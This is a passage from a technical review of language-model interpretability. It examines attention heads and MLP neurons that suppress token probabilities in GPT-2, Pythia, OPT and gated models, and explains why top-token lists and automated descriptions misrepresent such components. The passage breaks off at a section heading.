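L10H7 and L11H10 also appear in research on prompts that contradict what a model has learned. An example is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually copies "Indonesian", but these two heads push it towards "English". Researchers disagree about whether the heads oppose "Indonesian" because it is false or because it repeats a word from the prompt.

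*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two views of what suppressive attention heads do. It credits Ortu and colleagues (2024) with suggesting that the heads favour facts by suppressing the copying of false statements. The other view is that they suppress copying in general. Earlier experiments could not distinguish between these views because the copied statement was always false.

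Campregher and colleagues first repeated an experiment from Ortu and colleagues on 10,000 prompts. They multiplied the two heads' attention from the last position to the false token by a constant. In GPT-2, the number of factual answers rose from 412 with normal attention to 5,032 with five times the attention and 5,274 with ten times. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by similar amounts did not have this effect.

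They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat "English". With these prompts, strengthening the heads made factual answers less common, which suggests that the heads don't oppose only false statements. GPT-2's share of factual answers fell below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the corresponding heads tenfold also reduced the share to below 70%, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also".

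This is strong evidence against the idea that the heads act only on falsehoods. The fall is smaller than the earlier rise, but this can happen even if the heads don't distinguish true from false at all. When the prompt is true, the model's memory and the copying heads support the same token, so the same suppression has more to overcome. Multiplying an attention weight of 0.3 by ten gives 3, but attention weights cannot normally exceed 1, so the experiment tests the direction of the heads' effect but not its strength in ordinary text.

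Much of GPT-2's apparent recall of facts was probably copying from another part of the prompt. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the factual answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised factual answers from about 30% to 40% even when the subject's name did not contain the answer.

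Campregher and colleagues describe the heads as generally opposing induction, but their prompts repeat nearly the same sentence, so the results can't show whether the heads respond to the repetition or to the prediction it produces. For L10H7, the evidence from its weights suggests that it responds to the prediction. There is no comparable analysis of the Pythia heads. Some of these are more specialised. L20H18, the head in Pythia-6.9B that most favours factual answers overall, has a large effect when the answer is a place or a language but very little when it is an organisation. L24H5 favours the false statement for places and the fact for languages. Its average effect over all prompts is almost zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

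## Which MLP neurons lower token probabilities?

A suppressive attention head such as L10H7 finds a token earlier in the text and lowers its logit. An MLP neuron can only respond to what the residual stream already contains at its own position. In 2022, Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by raising the logits of good candidates, so that other tokens fall behind. Later studies found neurons that suppress tokens, located in the early layers of some models and the last layers of others. Much of the disagreement disappears when the layers are considered separately.

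### Tokens that lose the lead

Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer, using 2,000 examples from Wikipedia. They first identified cases where a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place and it stayed there. They compared these with cases where a layer lowered the rank of the top token, using the layer in each example that lowered it the most.

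In each case, they picked the ten neurons in that layer with the largest writes and recorded the scores those neurons gave the token. The table shows averages over more than a thousand cases of each kind.

| Model | The token | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model, 16 layers | takes the lead | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, 16 layers | loses the lead | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
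| GPT-2, 24 layers | takes the lead | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | loses the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

At least one neuron strongly promotes each token that becomes the top prediction. Tokens that lose the top position have a mean score near zero, which Geva and colleagues took to suggest that the layer does not eliminate them directly.

However, much of the suppression is not visible in the mean. In GPT-2, a token that loses the lead gets a score of −3.6 from one neuron and 4.0 from another, which roughly cancel. A token that takes the lead has an even lower minimum score, −4.9. So neurons with large writes often lower the logits of leading candidates, and tokens that take the lead differ mainly in having larger positive scores. The table also omits the token that overtook the previous leader, and both tokens' scores are needed to show that one fell because the other rose.

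The same paper contains evidence of suppression in the last layers. Through most of both models, the mean score for the leading token was zero or above. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, the lowest scores became strongly negative. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to two groups that make up under 2% of the output vectors. One group is in the upper layers and has unlikely tokens at the top of its projections, while the other occurs in all layers and has common words at the top. Both groups are active mainly when the text is at most three tokens long or when the next token is easy to guess, such as a full stop ending a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the upper-layer vectors pass on a finished prediction without changing its top tokens. But adding a vector can lower the leading token's probability even if the order of the top tokens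 stays the same.

Promoting some tokens can lower the probabilities of others. Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to bring out toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9%. Promoting harmless words is therefore an effective way to make toxic ones less likely, but this isn't evidence that the model normally works this way, because the researchers set the activations themselves.

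### Neurons that write against the current token

At each position, the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. The current token's identity could fade because later writes outweigh it. Voita and colleagues call this implicit loss and contrast it with explicit removal, in which a component writes the negative of the current token. They found evidence of explicit removal in the OPT models.

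They looked for token detectors, which are neurons that activate if and only if the current token is in a small set. A neuron qualified if it activated at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Under the initial filter, each set had one to five tokens, mostly variants of one word. The largest model has 66 billion parameters and about 2.4 million neurons, and 5,351 neurons in its first half qualified. Together, these neurons covered more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer covered mostly different ones.

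One detector in layer 5 of that model responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a leading space. The table shows the two ends of its projection.

| Top tokens | Score | Bottom tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| patterns | 0.11 | antry | −0.08 |
| conditions | 0.10 | bart | −0.08 |
| pattern | 0.10 | Weather | −0.07 |
| condition | 0.08 | Weather (with a space) | −0.07 |
| proof | 0.07 | weather (with a space) | −0.07 |

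The top tokens are plausible continuations, as in "weather patterns" and "weatherproof". The bottom tokens include the words that activate the neuron and two fragments with no obvious connection to it. More than 80% of the detectors suppressed the tokens that activate them, though those tokens were not always at the very bottom.

Unlike the copy suppression head L10H7, which responds to a token that the model predicts will come next, the "weather" neuron responds to a token that has just occurred. The neuron's direct effect on the prediction is probably small, since "weather" rarely follows "weather" and so already has a low probability. Its output may matter more to later layers. OPT uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a vector that points away from the unembedding row for "weather" also cancels part of the token's original embedding.

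The 80% figure is based only on the sign of the score, so it doesn't show how much of the embedding the neurons remove. It is well above chance, because a random vector would point away from a given token about half the time if the scores are centred near zero. Voita and colleagues did not test how removing these neurons changes the predictions. They present the detectors as an example of a mechanism for removing information, and that more modest claim is well supported.

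### Neurons that raise or lower a class of tokens

Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that affect the next token. They began with universal neurons, which activate on the same texts as some neuron in each of several models trained from different random seeds. To find out what these neurons write, they used several hundred yes-or-no labels for tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each label $y$ they calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's scores $z$ the label explains:

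$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(z \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(z \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(z)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of the vocabulary with the label, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance over the tokens in question. If a neuron lowers 350 year tokens by ten times the standard deviation within each group, the label "is a year" explains 41% of the variance, even though it applies to only 0.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

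In GPT-2 Medium, most universal neurons in the later layers had one of three functions:

- Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One of them raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowers the same range of years, and another lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two.

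Gurnee and colleagues used the skewness and kurtosis of every neuron's projection to find where these functions occur in five GPT-2 Medium models, each trained from a different seed. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five models. It also fits the strongly negative scores that Geva and colleagues found in the last two layers of a GPT-2 of the same size.

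GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, which could have produced this result. A late neuron whose output vector points away from a token's row in that matrix might be removing what is left of the current token, as the OPT detectors seem to do, instead of opposing a prediction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and got largely the same result. The shift to suppression near the end is well established for models with plain neurons, but the analysis only counts weight vectors and doesn't measure the neurons' effects on text.

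### Why lower a token that is about to appear?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of years, for example, tends to be active just before a token like "1970", although one would expect it to activate when a year would be wrong.

Their explanation is that these neurons activate when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a text has 10,000 positions. At 1,000 of them, such as after "in", the earlier layers give years a combined probability of 0.6, but a year follows at only 400. At the other 9,000, a year follows just 10 times. A suppression neuron that activates at the 1,000 positions and lowers the logit of every year by 0.81 would reduce their combined probability from 0.6 to 0.4, which reduces the loss because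 it matches how often a year follows there.

| | A year comes next | Something else comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 410 | 9,590 |
| Positions where the neuron activates | 400 (98%) | 600 (6%) |
| Change in loss where it activates | +0.41 | −0.41 |

The neuron activates before nearly every year and before only a small fraction of other tokens. Of the 1,000 positions where it activates, 400 are followed by a year, and there it makes the prediction worse. It improves the prediction at the other 600, so the average loss over all 1,000 falls by 0.08. Whether suppression helps depends on how often a year follows when the neuron is active, not on how often the neuron is active before a year. The same reasoning applies to L10H7, which raises the loss nearly as often as it lowers it.

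GPT-2 Medium has several neurons that raise the probability of year tokens and several that lower it. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons form an ensemble, in which each separately estimates whether a year comes next and their errors partly cancel. The order of the layers suggests that earlier layers promote candidate tokens and the last layers correct the model's confidence in them.

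The observations fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because the activation data show only when the neurons are active, not what the model would predict without them. One could remove the neurons that lower the probability of years and check whether the model then overestimates that probability at the positions where they had been active. If the model remained calibrated there, that would be evidence against the explanation.

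### Enrichment and depletion in gated models

Both of these studies used older models with plain neurons. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. Since the sign of a gated neuron's output vector is arbitrary, they compared each neuron's input and output, mainly using the cosine between the linear input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. This cosine doesn't change if both vectors change sign.

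Let $g = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)$. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron changes the stream from $x$ to $x + g\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$. The amount of the input direction in the stream then becomes

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot x_{\text{new}} = (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,\big(1 + g\; w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}\big)$$

If $g$ is positive and the two vectors point in similar directions, the second factor is greater than 1 and the neuron strengthens what it reads, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If the vectors point in roughly opposite directions, the factor is less than 1 and the neuron weakens what it reads, which they call depletion. With $g = 0.5$ and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}} = -0.8$, the factor is 0.6, so a value of 2 becomes 1.2 and a value of −2 becomes −1.2.

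A depletion neuron can therefore raise a token's logit as well as lower it, so depletion differs from suppression. If $w_{\text{in}}$ points towards the unembedding row for "these", the neuron lowers the logit of "these" when the residual stream also points towards that row, and raises it when the stream points away. For example, a neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B activates strongly when the stream contains words such as "today" and "nowadays" but little of "these", and it then raises the logit of "these". Its largest activation comes after "social media tools change and come and go at the drop of a hat", where "these days" would be a natural continuation.

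The full classification also uses the gate vector. If this vector is roughly perpendicular to the output vector, the enrichment or depletion is called "conditional", because it depends on a direction other than the one the neuron changes. The table below classifies OLMo-7B's neurons using a cut-off of 0.5 for the absolute value of each cosine. The last two columns use the weight-based rule for labelling neurons as promoting or suppressing.

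| Class | Cosine of input and output | Gate lies along the output line | Neurons | Labelled promoting | Labelled suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | yes | 260 | 21 | 0 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | no | 122,347 | 62 | 0 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | yes | 847 | 187 | 0 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | no | 12,483 | 87 | 1 |
| Proportional change | near 0 | yes | 23,942 | 136 | 206 |
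| Orthogonal output | near 0 | no | 192,377 | 826 | 203 |

Only one of the 410 neurons labelled as suppressing belongs to either depletion class, but depletion neurons can still lower tokens. Gerstner and Schütze found that the "again" neuron in the last layer often lowers "again", even though it is among the 187 depletion neurons labelled as promoting.

The pattern across layers doesn't depend on these labels. In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and output vectors is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write along a direction that they read, and most such neurons in the whole model are conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers have fewer such neurons, and many of them are depletion or proportional change neurons. The change at the end is a shift in the typical neuron and doesn't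 mean that strong depletion neurons are common. They make up only 0.2% of all neurons in OLMo-7B.

The older models differ. Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the first quarter of the network and are active on a large share of tokens. The OPT neurons that detect particular tokens and write against them are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a different internal structure, but the gate may not be the cause, because gated models also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and normalisation.

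One proposed explanation is that early enrichment adds related concepts to the stream, such as "Dublin" when it contains "Ireland", and that late depletion removes information the prediction doesn't need. The depth pattern is well supported, but its purpose remains a guess until someone runs the ablation experiments planned to test this explanation.

### Neurons that affect rare tokens

A neuron may also lower tokens according to how common they are. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons with an unusually large effect on rare tokens in the final MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They counted a token as rare if it was in the less frequent half of the vocabulary and was a correctly spelled English word. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time on about 25,000 tokens of web text and measured

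$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\text{loss} - \text{loss with neuron } i \text{ at its mean}\,\big|$$

They then ranked the neurons by this effect. In Pythia-410M, 87.4% had almost no effect. The effect of the next group fell with rank according to a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The top 1.7%, about 70 neurons, had larger effects than the line predicts. This top group emerged gradually during training. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu and Wang, 2025), found the same three-part ranking in several model families, but not for common tokens. This makes it less likely that the top neurons just have a large effect on everything.

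Liu and colleagues distinguish neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them. These labels describe a neuron's effect on the prediction, so a neuron can suppress rare tokens without having any at the bottom of its projection. It could raise the logits of common words, which lowers the probability of all other tokens. It could also act through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do, and the ablation would capture that effect. The measure can't by itself separate boosting neurons from suppressing ones, because the absolute value in its formula discards the direction of the change.

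The paper also argues that these neurons work together, but its evidence for this is mixed, and weaker than its evidence that a few neurons are influential. The main text reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group and 0.32 between boosting and suppressing neurons, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. The correlations in the appendix are much lower, between 0.004 and 0.052 within groups, and in GPT-2 Large both groups have lower correlations than random neurons. A cosine can be higher than a correlation because it doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation, so two neurons that are usually active can have a high cosine even if their activations don't rise and fall together.

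### How much of the promotion claim survives?

In the early layers, the claim is incomplete at least for OPT, where thousands of neurons promote likely continuations while suppressing the current token. This needn't contradict the near-zero means in GPT-2, because a detector is one neuron among thousands and an average over ten neurons could easily hide it. Vocabulary projections are also least reliable in these layers, so what looks like lowering a token's logit may mainly change the input to later layers.

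MLP neurons are still well described as promoting tokens from about the middle of the network until shortly before the end. In GPT-2 and Pythia, prediction neurons become steadily more common across these layers, and the leading token's mean score there in the 2022 analysis is not negative. The gated models are compatible with this because enrichment neurons dominate their early and middle layers, although an enrichment neuron can also strengthen a direction that lowers a token's probability.

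The claim does not hold as a general rule for the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues proposed revising it to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress tokens, and the evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia supports this revision. The evidence is weaker for gated models, because a shift towards depletion does not measure how many tokens have their probabilities lowered.

It is still unclear how much of a late layer's effect comes from suppression, because many suppression neurons could have a small combined effect. One could measure this by adapting the ablation that McDougall and colleagues used on L10H7. This would mean centring each late neuron's contribution to the logits, keeping only the large negative values, replacing the rest with averages, and measuring how much of the layer's effect on the prediction remains.

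## Why do top-token lists misdescribe suppressive components?

Sorting the vocabulary by a component's effect on the logits always puts some tokens first, even if the component doesn't promote any. For a suppression neuron, these tokens may be little more than noise. An attention head has no single token ranking, and some neurons change the model's confidence without moving any token up or down the ranking. Tools that describe components in words often start from the same top-token lists and repeat their errors.

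### What is left at the top

Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 350 year tokens by 4 and has almost no effect on the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary. The remaining scores can't all be exactly zero, because a vector of 768 numbers can't be perpendicular to tens of thousands of different unembedding rows. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the neuron's ranking looks roughly like this:

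| Token | Score | Standard deviations from the mean of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 10th | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 30th | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| The 350 years | −4 | −11.4 |

The 30 top tokens have scores within 0.1 of each other, and their order is close to random. They happen to rank first, but the neuron's real effect is on the bottom-ranked tokens. A neuron that raised the year tokens by 4 would have top scores of about 4, so the two neurons are easy to tell apart if the list includes scores, but not if it shows only tokens.

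Residue can also look meaningful. Related tokens have similar unembedding rows, so if "Tuesday" gets a slightly positive score by accident, "Wednesday" probably does too. This may partly explain why Geva and colleagues' annotators found themes even in the top tokens of random vectors.

The top-ranked tokens of a suppressive neuron can be meaningful. For the OPT neuron that detects "weather", the top score is larger in absolute value than any score at the bottom. To tell whether the top scores are meaningful, one has to compare them with the spread of scores across the whole projection.

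Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use such a comparison to describe features of transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from a large set of mostly inactive features. They project each feature's output vector onto the vocabulary and keep only the outliers, with a cut-off of 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. If the scores across GPT-2's vocabulary were normally distributed, only one or two tokens would exceed 4 by chance. None of the top tokens in the table above comes close to that cut-off.

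However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe this part of the result as the tokens a feature promotes. If the rule keeps only high outliers, the list for the year neuron would be empty. An empty list is less misleading than 30 arbitrary tokens, but it still omits the neuron's function. The researchers run the model to confirm that each proposed input token activates the feature, but they have no such test for the output tokens. They call the output tokens potentially noisy and treat them as optional.

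### Averaging over attended tokens

Averaging a copy-suppression head's rankings over all the tokens it might attend to produces a single list, but removes almost all the information in those rankings.

Consider an ideal head that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to by 5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Let $M_{tj}$ be the change in the logit of token $t$ when the head attends fully to token $j$. Then $M_{tj}$ is −5 if $t = j$ and 0 otherwise. The average for token $t$ over all $V = 50{,}257$ attended tokens is

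$$\bar m_t = \frac{1}{V}\sum_j M_{tj} = -\frac{5}{50{,}257} \approx -0.0001$$

The averaged head's projection has the same value for every token, so centring turns every value into zero. The head then has no top or bottom tokens and appears to do nothing, but in use it would lower the probability of "love" in the five-token example from 0.54 to 0.008.

Weighting the average by how often the head attends to each token doesn't solve the problem. If token $t$ receives a fraction $f_t$ of the head's attention, its average is $-5 f_t$. A token with 2% of the attention gets −0.1 and one with 0.1% gets −0.005. The bottom list therefore contains the tokens the head attends to most, although the head suppresses all of them equally strongly. The top list contains tokens that it never attends to, tied at zero.

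The same near-zero average that describes the ideal head poorly is a reasonable baseline for mean ablation. Replacing the head's output with this average removes almost the whole write of −5, so the ablation correctly shows a strong effect.

A better summary lines up the rankings on the attended token before averaging. For the ideal head, the diagonal entries $M_{tt}$ average −5. McDougall and colleagues similarly checked how low each diagonal entry ranked in its column for L10H7.

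Even a ranking for one attended token can have a misleading top. Each head in GPT-2 Small passes information through only 64 dimensions, so its token-by-token table has a rank of at most 64 and can't match the ideal table, which has rank 50,257. For any square matrix of rank $r$, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal's sum divided by $r$. If the diagonal of the centred table averages −5, this gives

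$$\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{t,j} M_{tj}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(5V)^2}{64\,V^2} = \frac{25}{64}$$

The root mean square of the entries is therefore at least 0.625. If a column's entries were normally distributed with that spread, the highest score would be about 2.6. A reader could easily conclude from a score of +2.6 that the component's function is to promote that token, but the score may only be a side effect of acting on 50,257 tokens through 64 dimensions.

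### Neurons that change confidence but not the ranking

The bottom list doesn't show what an entropy neuron does, because the neuron writes a long vector in a direction that has little direct effect on the logits. The neuron makes the probabilities more even by increasing $s$, the divisor in the final normalisation.

If the neuron adds $n\,w$ to a residual stream $x$, where $W_U w \approx 0$, the numerators of the logits stay almost the same and only the divisor changes. Assuming that the entries of $x$ and $w$ each have a mean of zero, and leaving out the learned shift, the new logits $\ell'$ and divisor $s'$ are

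$$\ell' \approx \frac{s}{s'}\,\ell, \qquad s'^2 = s^2 + \frac{2n\,(x\cdot w) + n^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the stream. If $n\,w$ is half as long as $x$ and perpendicular to it, $s'$ is 1.12 times $s$, and every logit shrinks to 89% of its former value. In the five-token example, "love" falls from 0.54 to 0.51 and "the" rises from 0.027 to 0.035. The order of the tokens doesn't change. Direct logit attribution holds $s$ fixed, so it gives the neuron a contribution of almost zero on every token.

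The entropy neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 in layer 23, has the 15th-largest weight norm in the model. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a vector that long probably has a use. They also found neuron 2882 in layer 22, whose output vector points almost the opposite way (cosine −0.886). Fixing this second neuron's activation at higher values reduced $s$ and made the predictions more confident. According to the formula, the neuron can reduce $s$ only if the stream already contains something along that line for it to cancel.

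These experiments set the activations by hand, so they don't show that the model uses the neurons to express uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. This may be because $x \cdot w$ was negative in those cases, so a moderate write along $w$ shortened the residual stream vector.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons at their natural activations. They split GPT-2 Small's unembedding into its singular directions and found that the singular values drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th of 768, so a component can write along the last dozen or so directions with almost no effect on any logit. They selected six neurons in the last layer with large weights and unusually even effects on the vocabulary. All six wrote almost exclusively along these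 directions.

They then mean-ablated each neuron on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the average absolute change in loss, once with the normalisation free to respond (the total effect) and once with its divisor fixed (the direct effect). For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The way the researchers chose the neurons almost guaranteed a small direct effect. The large total effect is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

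The pattern also holds across the rest of the layer. For each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues measured the length of the part of its output vector that lies in the last 12 directions, as a fraction of the vector's full length. For a random vector, this fraction would be about 0.125. The neurons with the largest fractions had the largest share of their effect through the normalisation. Results were similar in Llama 2 7B for the last 40 of its 4,096 directions, and they also report broadly consistent findings in five other models, including Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely the model's top prediction.

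Entropy neurons can have an effect similar to L10H7's. Stolfo and colleagues found that when text repeats an earlier sequence, these neurons raise the entropy of the prediction, which protects the model from a large loss when the repetition breaks off. The tokens that L10H7 suppresses appear at the bottom of its rankings, but the entropy neurons' effect doesn't appear in a token ranking.

The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons affect the ranking, but a short list shows only one end of a gradual change across the vocabulary. If such a neuron favours common tokens, its top list would contain words like "the" and "of", and a reader might conclude that it promotes function words. But it mainly moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which the model's predictions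 also tend to be close to when it is uncertain.

### Descriptions written from positive logits

Models have too many neurons and features for people to read every list, so researchers often have a language model write the descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up neurons and SAE features, has one such method, *np_token-act-pair-logits* (2025). It builds on an OpenAI method that gives a language model some texts with the neuron's activation on each token and asks for a short explanation. In May 2025, Neuronpedia added the top positive logits to the prompt. Its account of the change doesn't mention negative logits.

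For a suppression neuron, the example texts may make the error worse. GPT-2's year-suppressing neurons are most active just before years, so the examples would be full of dates. If the positive logits are uninformative, the describing model has no evidence that the neuron suppresses years and is likely to describe it as "years". That description correctly identifies when the neuron activates, but someone who increased the activation to get more dates would get fewer.

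This misdescription matters for steering, which changes a model's output by setting the activations of chosen features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) takes a feature's 20 highest-scoring tokens as a faithful explanation of its role. That is a sensible shortcut for features that mainly promote tokens, because steering would make those tokens more likely. For a suppressive feature, the 20 tokens could be arbitrary.

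### Tests that include the bottom tokens

Some recent methods include the bottom tokens. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the output. VocabProj takes the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high activation on 32 random prompts and takes the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the tokens. The paper's abstract mentions only the highest tokens, but its experimental settings include the lowest ones too.

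To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated text while steering the feature and, separately, two random features. A language model then chose which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the model chose correctly 56.5% of the time with VocabProj descriptions, 54.9% with TokenChange descriptions, and 49.2% with descriptions based only on texts that activate the feature. Information about the output evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the bottom tokens, because no version left them out.

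The test also can't detect a description with the wrong sign. For each feature, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two positive and two negative activations and combined all the text in one set. Steering the year neuron with a negative activation would produce more years, so the judge could match the text to "years" whether the description said the neuron promotes or suppresses them. They acknowledge that they did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones.

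They also looked for inputs that activate "dead" features, which had never activated on Neuronpedia's dataset. Using prompts built from both the top and the bottom tokens, they activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP ones. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. They do not report how many of these tokens came from the bottom, so the results don't compare the two ends.

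Avrahamy and colleagues do keep track of the sign. Their method of rotating a neuron's weight vector $w$ towards directions with high kurtosis is called ROTATE. It finds several such directions, which they call vocabulary channels, and obtains each channel $v$ by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{kurtosis}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis counts against closeness to the original vector. After each search, the method masks the tokens whose scores are far from the mean in either direction and searches again, up to 50 times. Since kurtosis doesn't depend on sign, the search can find a direction whose only distinctive tokens are at the bottom, and the skewness then shows which end to read.

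ROTATE extracts a channel with "ride", "riding" and "bike" from the output vector of one Gemma 2 2B neuron and labels it as suppressing riding. Another channel from the same vector promotes "mother" and "parent". The neuron's gate vector also has a channel for riding words. The suppressing and promoting labels assume that the neuron's activation is positive, as they do for any gated neuron.

There is some evidence that separating the signs improves descriptions. Avrahamy and colleagues described 20 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and had a language model judge which description better explained texts that activate the neuron. For positive activations, descriptions based only on the positively skewed channels of the linear input vector won 78.3% of their comparisons, while those based on all the channels won 35.0%. For negative activations, the corresponding figures were 57.5% and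 37.5%. The sample is small, and the test concerns when a neuron activates, so it is only indirect evidence about what a neuron suppresses.

Adding both ends of the ranking to the prompt had mixed results. In a similar comparison on 20 neurons, descriptions from example texts alone won 57.5% of the time for positive activations, and adding the top and bottom tokens of the two input vectors raised this to 67.5%. For negative activations, the added tokens reduced the win rate from 61.8% to 47.1%. This drop may be noise, or the describing model may have misread the lists, since a negative activation reverses the role of one of the two vectors.

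Top-token lists performed very poorly in a direct test. As a baseline for ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 50 highest tokens in a neuron's projection as its first channel, the next 50 as its second, and so on. They tried this on 20 neurons from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and described the channels the same way they described ROTATE's.

| | Repeated top 50 | ROTATE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
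| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Completeness | 4% | 55–60% | 20% |

Faithfulness is the share of channels for which sentences written to fit the description activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated sentences did. To measure completeness, a judge saw a text that activates the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from a list that also included four descriptions from other neurons. The baseline's completeness is so far below chance (20%) that the judge must have preferred the other neurons' descriptions, probably because a block of 50 consecutive tokens mixes unrelated concepts, which makes its description vague. FastICA, a standard technique that also looks for heavy-tailed directions, did better, with a faithfulness of 0.25, but its completeness of 18% was only about chance.

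This is strong evidence that cutting the top of a ranking into blocks is a bad way to describe a neuron, but it doesn't show that leaving out the bottom tokens was the cause. Both measures test what activates a neuron, and ROTATE differs from the baseline in more than how it treats the two ends of the ranking. In a separate check on 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle.

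The check did not cover output vectors, where the same result would be a problem. A neuron writes its whole output vector at once. If a channel's tokens are near the middle of the whole vector's ranking, the other channels must largely cancel that channel's effect on them, and the neuron's direct effect on those tokens is small. A channel's tokens can therefore describe part of the weights accurately even though the neuron barely changes those tokens' logits.

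Avrahamy and colleagues tested output vectors by scaling up a neuron's vector, inserting it into the model in place of a token's representation, and having the model generate text from it. Removing one channel from the vector reduced the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel raised their frequency by 14 to 24%, so the channels are separable parts of the vector. However, the researchers inserted the vector before the first layer, at a far greater length than usual, so the experiment doesn't measure how the neuron changes the logits in ordinary text.

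ROTATE also doesn't help with entropy neurons, because it searches for directions in which a few tokens stand out. Avrahamy and colleagues list such neurons among the components their method can't describe.

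## When do bottom-ranked tokens carry information?

A bottom list can be as uninformative as a top list, so showing both doesn't solve the problem by itself. Multiplying GPT-2's unembedding matrix by a random 768-dimensional vector will still give some ten tokens the lowest scores. A bottom list is evidence of suppression if its scores are lower, or its tokens have more in common, than expected by chance. Many published lists meet neither condition, and some begin with a token unrelated to the feature.

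### The bottom list of a random direction

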